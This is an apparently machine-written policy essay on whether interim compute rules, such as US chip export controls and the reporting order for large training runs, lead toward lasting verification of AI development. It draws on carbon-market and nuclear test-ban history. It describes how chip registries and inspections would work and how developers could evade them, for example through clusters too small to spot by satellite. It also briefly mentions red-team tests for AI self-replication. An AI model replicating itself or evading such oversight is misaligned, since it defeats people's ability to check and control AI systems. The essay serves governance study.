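# Whether stopgap compute rules build toward lasting verification of AI development or crowd it out

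## What the dispute is about

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it runs on. A government can require companies to report large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. It can also require licences to export advanced chips, or send inspectors into data centres. A *stopgap compute rule* is a measure of this kind that can take effect within months and has known gaps. A *durable verification regime* is a lasting arrangement, in law or treaty, that lets outsiders check what large AI computers are doing.

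No government has built a lasting system for verifying AI development. The United States has adopted, dropped and partly revived a series of stopgap compute rules since October 2022, when it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. People who want a lasting system disagree about whether these stopgaps bring it closer. Some expect *carry-over*, in which even a leaky rule leaves behind something a better rule can use, such as a legal power or a set of records. Others expect *crowding out*, in which a weak rule uses up the support, trust or leverage that a strong one would need.

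### Why computing power

Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for starting verification with chips: frontier AI requires computing power, large installations are easy to spot, governments can withhold chips, engineers can measure what chips do, and very few companies are involved.

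A few companies control the bottlenecks in making AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

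The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car travels, which makes operations per second the car's speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual reference for comparison, has a top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day.

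A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation or computing power above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. One H100 chip running at full speed would take roughly 58,500 days to perform that much computation, so 10,000 of them would take about six days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of a chip's top speed.

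The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. In a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) moved chips bound for China with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

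### What a durable regime would need

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their policies into those that bring new chips into monitoring, those that keep monitored chips within the rules, and those that find undeclared chips.

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of these jobs, which is why seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chips and their locations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could trace most of them to an owner, which still leaves about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reveal sites of about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts and have conspicuous cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's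 or a supermarket's. Registering chips at the factory avoids the search, but only for chips made after the registry begins.

A record of where chips are is useful only with proof that they are still there. Inspectors can count the chips in person, or a chip can respond to signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its response limits how far it can be from each server.

Verification also has to establish what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre logs its jobs, a verifier repeats a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. With the figures above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. If the verifier has confirmed nine tenths of that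 work, the remaining tenth is too little for a 10^25 run. If the same share goes unchecked for a second month, the total slightly exceeds 10^25, so the checking has to be continuous as well as thorough.

All this requires inspectors and a legal mandate that lets them demand records, enter buildings and act on what they find. Seven of the eight proposals include inspectors. Inspections across borders also require the consent of other states, which governments have reasons to withhold. The UN board's scientists warn that even a computer's location or capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, but concede that these may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

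Stopgap rules cover little of that list. Reporting rules require a developer or cloud company to tell the government about large training runs or clusters. They supply a mandate and some data, but no means of checking either. Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves.

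Export licensing requires sellers to get permission before shipping certain chips to certain countries. This creates a record at the border, but the record becomes outdated. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out that BIS's files show cumulative shipments, so an inspector can't use them to determine what should be in a particular building today. Smuggling through third countries makes the records even less reliable as a guide to where chips are. Location checks track chips after the sale and come closest to being a component of a lasting verification regime, but they don't show what the chips are being used for.

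### The case for carry-over

The UN board's scientists advise starting a verification regime with self-reporting and audit trails, because verification built into chips would take years to spread. Haydn Belfield goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), treating the US chip controls of October 2022 as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime. In his view, that regime could grow into a treaty whose members deny top chips to states that fail an international agency's safeguards.

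Stopgap rules might leave five things for lasting verification to build on. One is legal authority. BIS already requires one class of approved data centre to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest widening that duty, which should be easier than creating a new one. Another is staff who have learned to audit a cluster or recognise a front company. Stopgap rules may not produce many of them, since BIS is short of money and its technology is old. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would make up the shortfall, and they want private auditors to do much of the checking.

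Data suffers most from delay, because inspectors must later search for any chip whose sale nobody logged. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that a global registry could start voluntarily, before any law requires it.

Tools built to enforce stopgap rules may not carry over to lasting verification. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), expect checks on exported chips to be among the first uses of verification hardware. They also observe that a country enforcing its own export controls does not need foreigners to trust its device. A treaty does require that trust, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a location check that American engineers wrote for American purposes unless they could examine it for back doors.

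The last form is definitions, which are the easiest to reuse because a drafter can simply copy a threshold. Whether they should be copied is disputed. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball objects that firms already try to cut the cost of computing power, which undermines a threshold, and that the threshold gives them another reason to do so. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that nothing else keeps the burden off small developers so well. Experience does support frequent revision. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that in October 2023 BIS had to drop a criterion based on the speed of links between chips because Nvidia had designed special models for China around it.

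The argument that stopgap compute rules build toward lasting verification depends largely on a judgement about what would happen without them. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, defends imperfect state safety laws, arguing that rejecting them usually results in no law at all. Salib, a law professor, was writing about safety plans and liability, but compute rules also raise the question of what would have existed in their place.

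### The case for crowding out

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), a look back at two years of lobbying for AI safety rules, gives the fullest statement of the opposing view. Leicht argues that such rules use up political support partly because they impose paperwork and limits immediately, while their benefit is a future disaster that does not happen, so nobody feels better off. To win them, advocates also have to describe vivid dangers, and when those are slow to appear, people are less likely to believe the next warning.

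The opposition, by contrast, gets organised. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, and Leicht notes that many critics stayed hostile even after its sponsors made substantive concessions. He expects them to be more effective next time because they already know each other and their best lines of attack.

False reassurance can prevent stronger rules even when nobody opposes them. A legislator can point to a reporting rule and ask why anyone wants more, even though nobody checks the reports. This is the hardest of the four harms to document because it keeps people from proposing stronger rules in the first place.

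Losing leverage or trust abroad most directly affects the prospects for a treaty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan struggling to plan around American rules that keep changing. Reversing a rule does not restore the earlier position either. After Washington lifted a 2026 ban on Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, an article in Lawfare predicted that the damage to trust among users worldwide would be difficult to repair. The Japanese lab Sakana was already advertising a model free of "the risk of export controls". Chips are useful in bargaining only while the other side wants them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but none had gone through by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected.

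Supporters of chip controls answer that China would have no reason to accept limits if it could race on equal terms. That is a fair point about bargaining, but a bargain also needs each side to believe the other will keep it. The same rule can therefore increase leverage while reducing trust.

Leicht and the carry-over camp, which expects stopgap rules to build toward lasting verification, are closer than they sound on government AI safety institutes. He praises the institutes for building expertise while meeting little resistance, and wishes advocates had used their first opportunity to push for bodies like these. He objects to binding rules that come too early. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Ball makes a related case for waiting until the dangers are clearer and then writing a law that fits them.

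### Evidence that would tell them apart

If stopgap rules carry over into later ones, a later rule should reuse something identifiable, such as the same legal power, the same office, or a definition copied from the earlier text. Ansari regards President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, as a precedent showing that governments can administer compute reporting. That claim is about what others could learn from the order, and showing carry-over would require evidence that someone has relied on it.

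Reuse is also weak evidence if the later rule, or what it reused, would have existed anyway. Outsiders can already estimate a good deal without a reporting law. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, for instance, puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly a quarter, so a government gains little by requiring a report of the same figure. It gains more by collecting facts that public sources lack, such as the location of each chip.

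Evidence of crowding out would be that the rule strengthened its opponents, for example by bringing them new money, a standing coalition, or a bill to forbid such rules altogether. Elections and commercial interests can produce the same signs, so a claim of crowding out has to show that the stopgap caused them. Carry-over is easier to document, because it leaves texts that anyone can cite, while crowding out shows up mostly as laws that never appeared. Counting surviving clauses will therefore make stopgaps look better than they were unless the count also allows for the harm they did. The same rule can have both effects, leaving a useful definition and a hardened opposition.

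### Why short timelines sharpen the choice

Ansari cites an estimate that metering and enforcement hardware built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Salib calls four years "an eternity in the world of AI".

Some people draw the opposite lesson because they expect slower progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) defended weaker chip controls on the premise that AI had reached a plateau. Developments during the rest of the year did not support that premise.

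Delay also makes eventual verification harder. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for five and a half years, the shortest of Ansari's timetables, a result that now takes 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^22. A dozen H100s could do that in a month, and they would be too few to detect by satellite.

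Only low-technology verification remains possible at short notice. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. This needs little research but a great deal of government consent, which critics say stopgaps use up. So the shorter the timeline, the more harm a wasted effort does, and the less likely it is that waiting will produce anything better.

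The way out of that bind depends on whether the amount of political support is fixed. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the possibility that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. In that case, having a draft law and a half-built registry ready might be worth more than the goodwill lost in preparing them. Leicht accepts part of this. His argument assumes that danger rises fairly smoothly, and he grants that it is weaker if progress comes in jumps without any big warning. He adds that anyone who believed the first opportunity was the only one should have pushed harder.

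## What earlier stopgaps led to in climate policy and arms control

In climate policy and arms control, governments have often adopted a weak measure first and promised a stronger one later. Sometimes the stronger one came within a few years. But the full ban on nuclear tests came 33 years after the partial one and is still not in force, and Australia's Parliament repealed the country's carbon price after only two years. These cases involve different technologies and opponents from the dispute over computing power, but enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

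### How one policy shapes the next

Political scientists call a policy's effects on later politics *policy feedback*. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", but for decades other political scientists mostly studied how politics produces policies. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the work that had begun to correct this and separated several effects that the term had not distinguished.

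A policy can lead both its beneficiaries and its opponents to organise. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, American veterans organised to demand better ones. Pierson gives the example of business opposition to the wave of US regulation in the early 1970s. Those laws applied to companies in many industries at once, which gave a shared interest to executives who had never had much in common. They formed or revived national lobbies such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. Leicht describes critics of AI safety bills finding each other in the same way.

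Policies also change what a government can do. Sweden ran public works programmes before the Depression, so it had the administrators to run larger ones. Britain had offices for paying unemployment benefit, and it expanded the benefit. Pierson expects this effect to matter mainly where a policy requires intrusive and complicated oversight, because general administrative skill does not transfer easily to such work. Auditing what a data centre has computed is that kind of work.

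The last effect is lock-in, in which people make commitments around a rule that then make it harder to replace. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's wages, so a switch to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Ronald Reagan could not overcome this obstacle, but Margaret Thatcher could in Britain, where the scheme was much less developed. Pierson adds that lock-in usually removes an alternative without any visible fight over it, which is one reason crowding out is so hard to document. He also warns that reliable claims about how often policy feedback happens are rare, although persuasive examples are easy to find.

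Most economists regard a carbon price, either a tax on emissions or a market in permits to emit, as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but few governments started with one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, describe how California and the European Union first supported clean technologies. This made the technologies cheaper and created companies with an interest in stricter policy, and both effects made carbon pricing easier to adopt. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this loop the "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Meckling and colleagues also warn that subsidised companies may capture too much of the money and then defend the early policy against a better one.

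In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) define a "ratcheting-up sequence" as a series of policies in which the effects of an early one overcome a barrier to a stricter one, a definition that other fields can use. They list four kinds of barrier: cost, the resistance of groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. Anyone who claims to have found such a sequence has to show that the barrier existed, how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues concede that this is very hard to do rigorously. They published a journal version, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, in 2018.

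Many claims about first steps fail this test, because a strong rule that merely comes after a weak one doesn't prove that the weak one helped. The test also separates two claims that advocates tend to merge, since an easy start may make a hard measure possible without making it any smaller. In the University of Toronto's *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026), Jessica Green reports on a model of the US economy that compares starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. For the same long-term cut in emissions, the subsidy-first path still needed later penalties of similar size.

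### The EU's trial carbon market

The European Union opened its Emissions Trading System in January 2005. Every year, power stations and large factories had to surrender one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they had emitted, and they could trade permits. The EU chose a market over a tax largely because, as Pahle and colleagues note, an EU-wide tax needs the consent of every member state.

The first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, was a trial. Each government decided how many permits its companies received and gave away nearly all of them. Nobody had reliable emissions figures for individual plants, so governments relied on estimates from the companies, which had an incentive to overstate their emissions. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that plants had emitted several percent less in 2005 than their permits allowed. The price of a permit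 fell from about €30 to less than half of that within weeks. Companies could not keep spare permits for the next phase, so by the end of 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing.

The trial phase of the EU's carbon market did little to limit emissions, and voters noticed that electricity companies were charging customers for permits the companies had received free. But it left verified emissions records for more than ten thousand plants, because even a badly calibrated market required companies to measure their emissions, pay accredited verifiers to check them, and report the results to a public registry. For the second phase, which began in 2008, the European Commission used these records to cut the permits proposed in national plans, setting the total about 6.5% below verified 2005 emissions. From 2013 a single EU-wide cap replaced the national plans, and power companies in most countries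 had to buy their permits at auction.

Of the sequences in this section, this one comes closest to passing the test set by Pahle and colleagues. The barrier was that governments lacked both plant-level data and people who could administer a permit market. The trial produced both, and the stricter cap used the data directly. According to Pahle and colleagues, Germany's environment ministry took charge of the system in 2003 and had to build up its expertise and emissions data as it went along, which led to an emissions trading authority with about 160 staff. They add that the authority's work has been mostly administrative, with little influence on later policy, so a trained agency does not by itself push for stronger rules.

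On one account, governments gave industry free permits to win its consent, and the later auctions suggest that governments can withdraw such concessions. The withdrawal was only partial, and energy-intensive manufacturers kept most of their free permits long after power companies had lost theirs.

The price also took a long time to have much effect. The recession that began in 2008 created a new surplus of permits, and the price stayed below €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017. Near the end of that period, Pahle and colleagues asked whether such a low price meant that a decade had produced no progress. They suggested looking instead at whether the institutions could support something stricter. That turned out to be good advice, as governments tightened the cap and took surplus permits off the market. In February 2023, sixteen years after the first permits became worthless, the price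 passed €100 for the first time.

### Australia's carbon price

Australia went through the same steps in a different order. In 2007 its parliament required large companies to report their emissions and energy use under one national system. A Labor government then proposed an emissions market, and the Senate voted it down twice in 2009. The Greens voted against it because they thought its targets were too weak and its compensation for polluters too generous. On the second vote, two opposition senators broke with their party to support the bill, so the Greens' votes would have been enough to pass it.

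The Greens got a stronger scheme two years later, when a minority Labor government needed their support. From July 2012, the country's largest emitters paid A$23 per tonne of emissions. The price was to rise for three years, after which a market would set it. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, made repeal the centre of his campaign, won the election of September 2013, and got it through parliament in July 2014.

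Both sides of the argument about stopgaps can use this story. Someone who shares Salib's preference for an imperfect law over none would say that the Greens turned down a modest scheme with some support on both sides of parliament and ended up with nothing. By the 2013 election, a weaker law passed in 2009 would have been law for about two years longer than the later one. But the same opponents would also have seen it as a tax, and nobody can say whether it would have survived their opposition.

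The reporting law remained in place after the carbon price ended, as did the Clean Energy Regulator, the agency the Gillard government had set up to run the pricing scheme. Abbott's government used the law as the basis for its own policy, which limited the emissions of any facility that released more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The limits took effect in 2016 but were so loose that they constrained very few companies. In 2023 a new Labor government made them fall by 4.9% a year and let facilities trade credits, so Australian heavy industry again faced a kind of carbon market, based on the 2007 reporting law.

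The repealed price was not responsible for all of this, since the reporting law predated it. The regulator is a better example of carry-over, because the government created it for the price. The case does show that reporting survived a change of government and the price did not. Reporting cost companies little, and any government needed the figures, if only to meet its treaty obligations, whereas the price appeared on electricity bills.

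Australia's carbon price lasted two years even though it was a statute, and statutes are commonly recommended as more durable than agency rules. Pahle and colleagues point out that an agency can undo its own rules, while repealing a law takes a vote of the legislature, and they describe how California turned a series of agency rules into statutes for that reason. California's climate law survived an attempt to suspend it by ballot initiative in 2010, which they attribute partly to utilities and renewable energy companies whose interests had formed under decades of earlier energy policy. Australia's carbon price had no time to build similar support.

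### Whether weak measures lower support for strong ones

Histories like these cannot show what would have happened without the weak measure. Experiments can test only the narrower question of whether a small step makes people less willing to support a large one.

The best-known test of crowding out followed the 2011 Fukushima disaster, after which Japan shut down most of its nuclear reactors and a national campaign asked people to save electricity. About four years later Seth Werfel, a Stanford graduate student, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants in total, published as *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). In the main experiment, half of about 12,000 people ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign, and then everyone answered whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The people who had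 filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax, according to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017).

The effect was larger among people who had ticked more boxes. The checklist group also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities, so the list seems to have made the problem look closer to solved. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that a group given a shorter list with a single easy action supported the tax slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

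Werfel's participants were thinking about their own behaviour, not a government's choice between a weak rule and a strong one. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein came closer to that choice in 2019 with six American experiments that set two government policies side by side. One was a carbon tax, usually of $40 a tonne. The other was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them, which would give households a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

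In the first experiment, 201 people decided which policies they would adopt. When the tax was the only option, 70% chose it. When the nudge was also available, 55% chose the tax, even though they could adopt both. A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, just short of statistical significance. In another experiment, the description of the tax stressed its effect on the cost of living, and support for the tax was 45% when it was offered alone and 26% when the green nudge was also available. A nudge about retirement savings had no such effect, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

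The result most relevant to compute rules comes from graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Even in this group, 76% of those who considered the tax before the nudge supported the tax, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. Across all the climate experiments, the effect averaged 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest by the conventions of psychology but large enough to decide a close vote.

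In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the nudge came first but its description said it would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed. People had apparently treated the nudge as a substitute for the tax because they overestimated its effect.

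Other researchers have looked for crowding out and found much less of it. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) pooled experiments on whether one green action changes a person's willingness to take another. The average effect on support for policies was −0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) reports a study of 3,373 Americans modelled on Werfel's. A checklist lowered support for a carbon tax when the description put the cost on individuals, at around $60 a month, but not when it put the cost on industry. Even with the personal cost, support rose if people first wrote a sentence or two on how their actions related to their values.

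The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* reports on three US surveys from 2021 and 2022, with about 5,900 people in total. Reminders of past green actions made people feel that they had done enough, but did not change support for a tax on individuals and raised support for a tax on companies. So the feeling of having done enough, which is the mechanism Werfel proposed, does not reliably lead to opposition.

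The most direct challenge is *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), in which people in Iran and Australia saw lists of climate measures made up mostly or entirely of either lifestyle changes or government policies. The type of list made no significant difference to support for government action among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 625 members of the Australian public. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Iranians and Australians may be less inclined than Americans or Japanese to see lifestyle changes and government policies as rivals. But the study's design may matter as much as nationality. Participants rated how effective the measures were. They did not have to decide whether to adopt a painful policy while an easy one was on offer, which is the situation in which the American experiments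 found the effect.

More than one research group has found this effect. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Reading about the importance of individual action reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture more than it reduced their support for biodiversity policy.

Across these experiments, crowding out is real but conditional. It tends to appear when people think the weak measure addresses the same problem as the strong one, and the strong one would cost them something. It shrinks or disappears when somebody else pays. Most voters would not notice the cost of a rule on AI chips, so crowding out is probably not a concern among the public. It is more likely among legislators and officials, who do choose between an easy bill and a hard one. The policy school graduates are the only sample here that resembles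 them.

All of these studies also measured opinions within minutes. A policy that has been running for years can instead increase support for stricter ones, if people think it works. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, surveyed Swiss voters just before the June 2021 referendum in which they narrowly rejected a stricter climate law. Voters who thought earlier programmes had been effective were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, especially if they were conservative or cared little about the climate. This is a correlation, and people who already like climate policy may judge its record kindly.

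### The partial ban on nuclear tests

By the early 1960s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and people around the world were angry about it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It lowered its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three, and neither side compromised further.

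In July 1963 the three governments set the inspection problem aside and agreed on a treaty within two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal and included no inspections. In the preamble, the parties said they sought to end "all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and would keep negotiating.

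After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground. Each carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after 1963. Critics argue that the treaty relieved the pressure that might have produced a full ban. This is plausible, because the public had been angry about fallout, which had largely stopped. To win support for ratification from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Senate, President Kennedy also committed the government to an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of other countries' explosions. The first three commitments strengthened the testing that a full ban would have had to end.

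The argument's weak point is its assumption that the pressure would have achieved something useful. Without the partial ban, the dispute over inspections would have remained, and the result may well have been more years of fallout followed by the same deadlock. The treaty did end nearly all atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, though France and China continued.

Kennedy's fourth promise mattered most for verification. The Pentagon's research agency had begun funding seismology around 1960 because of the test ban talks, and the money built a standard network of more than a hundred stations in dozens of countries. The treaty gave Washington a continuing reason to fund this work. The agreements improved as detection did. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty took effect only in 1990, after they added a protocol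 that let each side measure explosions on the other's territory. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996, with a global network of more than 300 monitoring stations.

The missile treaties of the same period offer some support for the idea that progress on verification can come before political agreement and help produce it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that new methods of checking missiles widened the range of realistic deals in the late Cold War, eventually making the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

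Still, 33 years passed between the partial ban and the full one, and the end of the Cold War explains much of the final push. The 1996 treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

### The interim nuclear deal with Iran

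In November 2013 Iran reached a six-month agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, get rid of its stock of 20% material, which is much closer to weapons grade, and stop installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return it got about $7 billion in sanctions relief, but the main sanctions on its oil and banks stayed in place. The parties gave themselves a year to agree on a permanent deal and start carrying it out.

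The agreement also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, into places its ordinary inspection rights did not cover. Inspectors got daily access to the two enrichment plants and could visit uranium mines, uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

Opponents expected the interim nuclear deal with Iran to crowd out a better one. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called it a historic mistake, and critics in Washington predicted that companies would rush back to Iran and the sanctions would collapse. But the sanctions largely held, the parties extended the interim deal twice, and they reached the permanent agreement in July 2015. It turned access to workshops and mines into continuous surveillance, for 20 years for key centrifuge parts and 25 years for uranium ore concentrate.

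Inspection terms from Iran's 2013 interim nuclear deal carried over into the 2015 agreement less than two years later. The link is easy to trace because the 2015 text extended the same kinds of access to the same kinds of site. It is less clear whether the interim deal caused the later one. Iran had elected a more conciliatory president in June 2013 and was under severe economic strain, and both could explain the two agreements. But twenty months of inspections gave each side evidence, which it had previously lacked, that the other would keep its commitments.

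In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. It stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures in February 2021 and removed the agency's cameras in June 2022. The IAEA reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuge parts Iran had made and could not reconstruct the record. After Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, Iran suspended all cooperation with the inspectors.

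Withdrawing from the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement was easy under American law because it was never a treaty, so a president could leave without Congress. Majorities in both houses had also opposed it. The United States could restore its sanctions within months, but inspectors could not recover the years of surveillance they had missed.

### When a stronger rule followed

Europe and Iran are the two cases in which a stronger measure came quickly, and in both the first step gave the drafters of the next one verified information. Existing compute rules mostly don't provide this. Ansari found that they rely on companies' own figures, roughly as Europe did when it issued too many permits. The EU's trial corrected that mistake only because it included independent verifiers from the start. A reporting rule for training runs could do the same if it funded audits of even a small sample. Without audits,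 it would leave behind a definition and unverified numbers.

Both first steps also had an end date and a named successor. The EU had fixed the start of its second phase before the first began, and the Iran deal would have lapsed without renewal. The 1963 treaty had no end date and mentioned further negotiations only in its preamble. A deadline forces governments to revisit a weak rule when its failings are visible, but it is risky because the rule may expire without a replacement, and an unfriendly government could let that happen without having to repeal anything.

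The test ban shows a different risk of partial rules. Negotiators banned only the tests they could detect from a distance, and testing moved out of sight. A compute treaty that relied on satellite images would similarly encourage developers to move from large data centres to ones too small to spot. Harack and colleagues plan for this by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many smaller sites with little loss of efficiency. They also consider compute harder to verify than nuclear tests in the air, because any country with the right instruments can detect such a test, while a satellite can't show which computation a building is running. They conclude that checking the computations requires the cooperation of the country that hosts them.

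That requirement makes Iran the closest precedent for an international regime. Inspectors got in because each side gave the other something it wanted. American chip export controls may supply leverage, as the sanctions on Iran did, but Washington imposed them on its own and China agreed to nothing in return, so they contain no equivalent of the access that carried over in 2015. Harack and colleagues think, however, that work done now on verification methods can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to a state's secrets, and that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. Seismology played that role in nuclear arms control, and governments funded it whether or not they were making progress on a treaty.

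The domestic climate cases suggest that it matters who benefits from a rule. California's rules had companies to defend them. A verification regime has few natural beneficiaries, and the companies that would have to comply are among the richest in the world. The private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald want might come to defend verification, much as accredited emissions verifiers did in Europe, but they might also defend a weak form of auditing that suits them. Pahle and colleagues cite evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies, built up by early subsidies, resisted a stricter carbon price that would have replaced those subsidies.

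Pahle and colleagues note that when environmental rules exempt existing plants, the exemption is hard to reverse. A registry that covers only new chips would likewise exempt the millions already sold. If the registry starts soon, this would be less serious than it was for coal plants, because chips wear out and become obsolete much faster.

In the experiments, people let a weak policy displace a strong one when they overestimated the weak policy, but stopped once they knew how little it would do. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) gives the related advice of presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. An official who introduces a reporting threshold could say plainly that nobody will check the reports yet and that the rule can't detect a hidden cluster. Officials rarely describe their own rules that way, because doing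 so gives opponents an argument against having the rule at all.

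## Reporting on large training runs, ordered and revoked (October 2023 to January 2025)

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make private companies report very large training runs and computing clusters. The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, and the section contained the first compute threshold that any government put into force.

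### Who had to report what

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting rules, with separate duties for models and hardware (Federal Register, 2023). For models, a company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training against intruders. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy the model, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, the results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real events, and self-replication.

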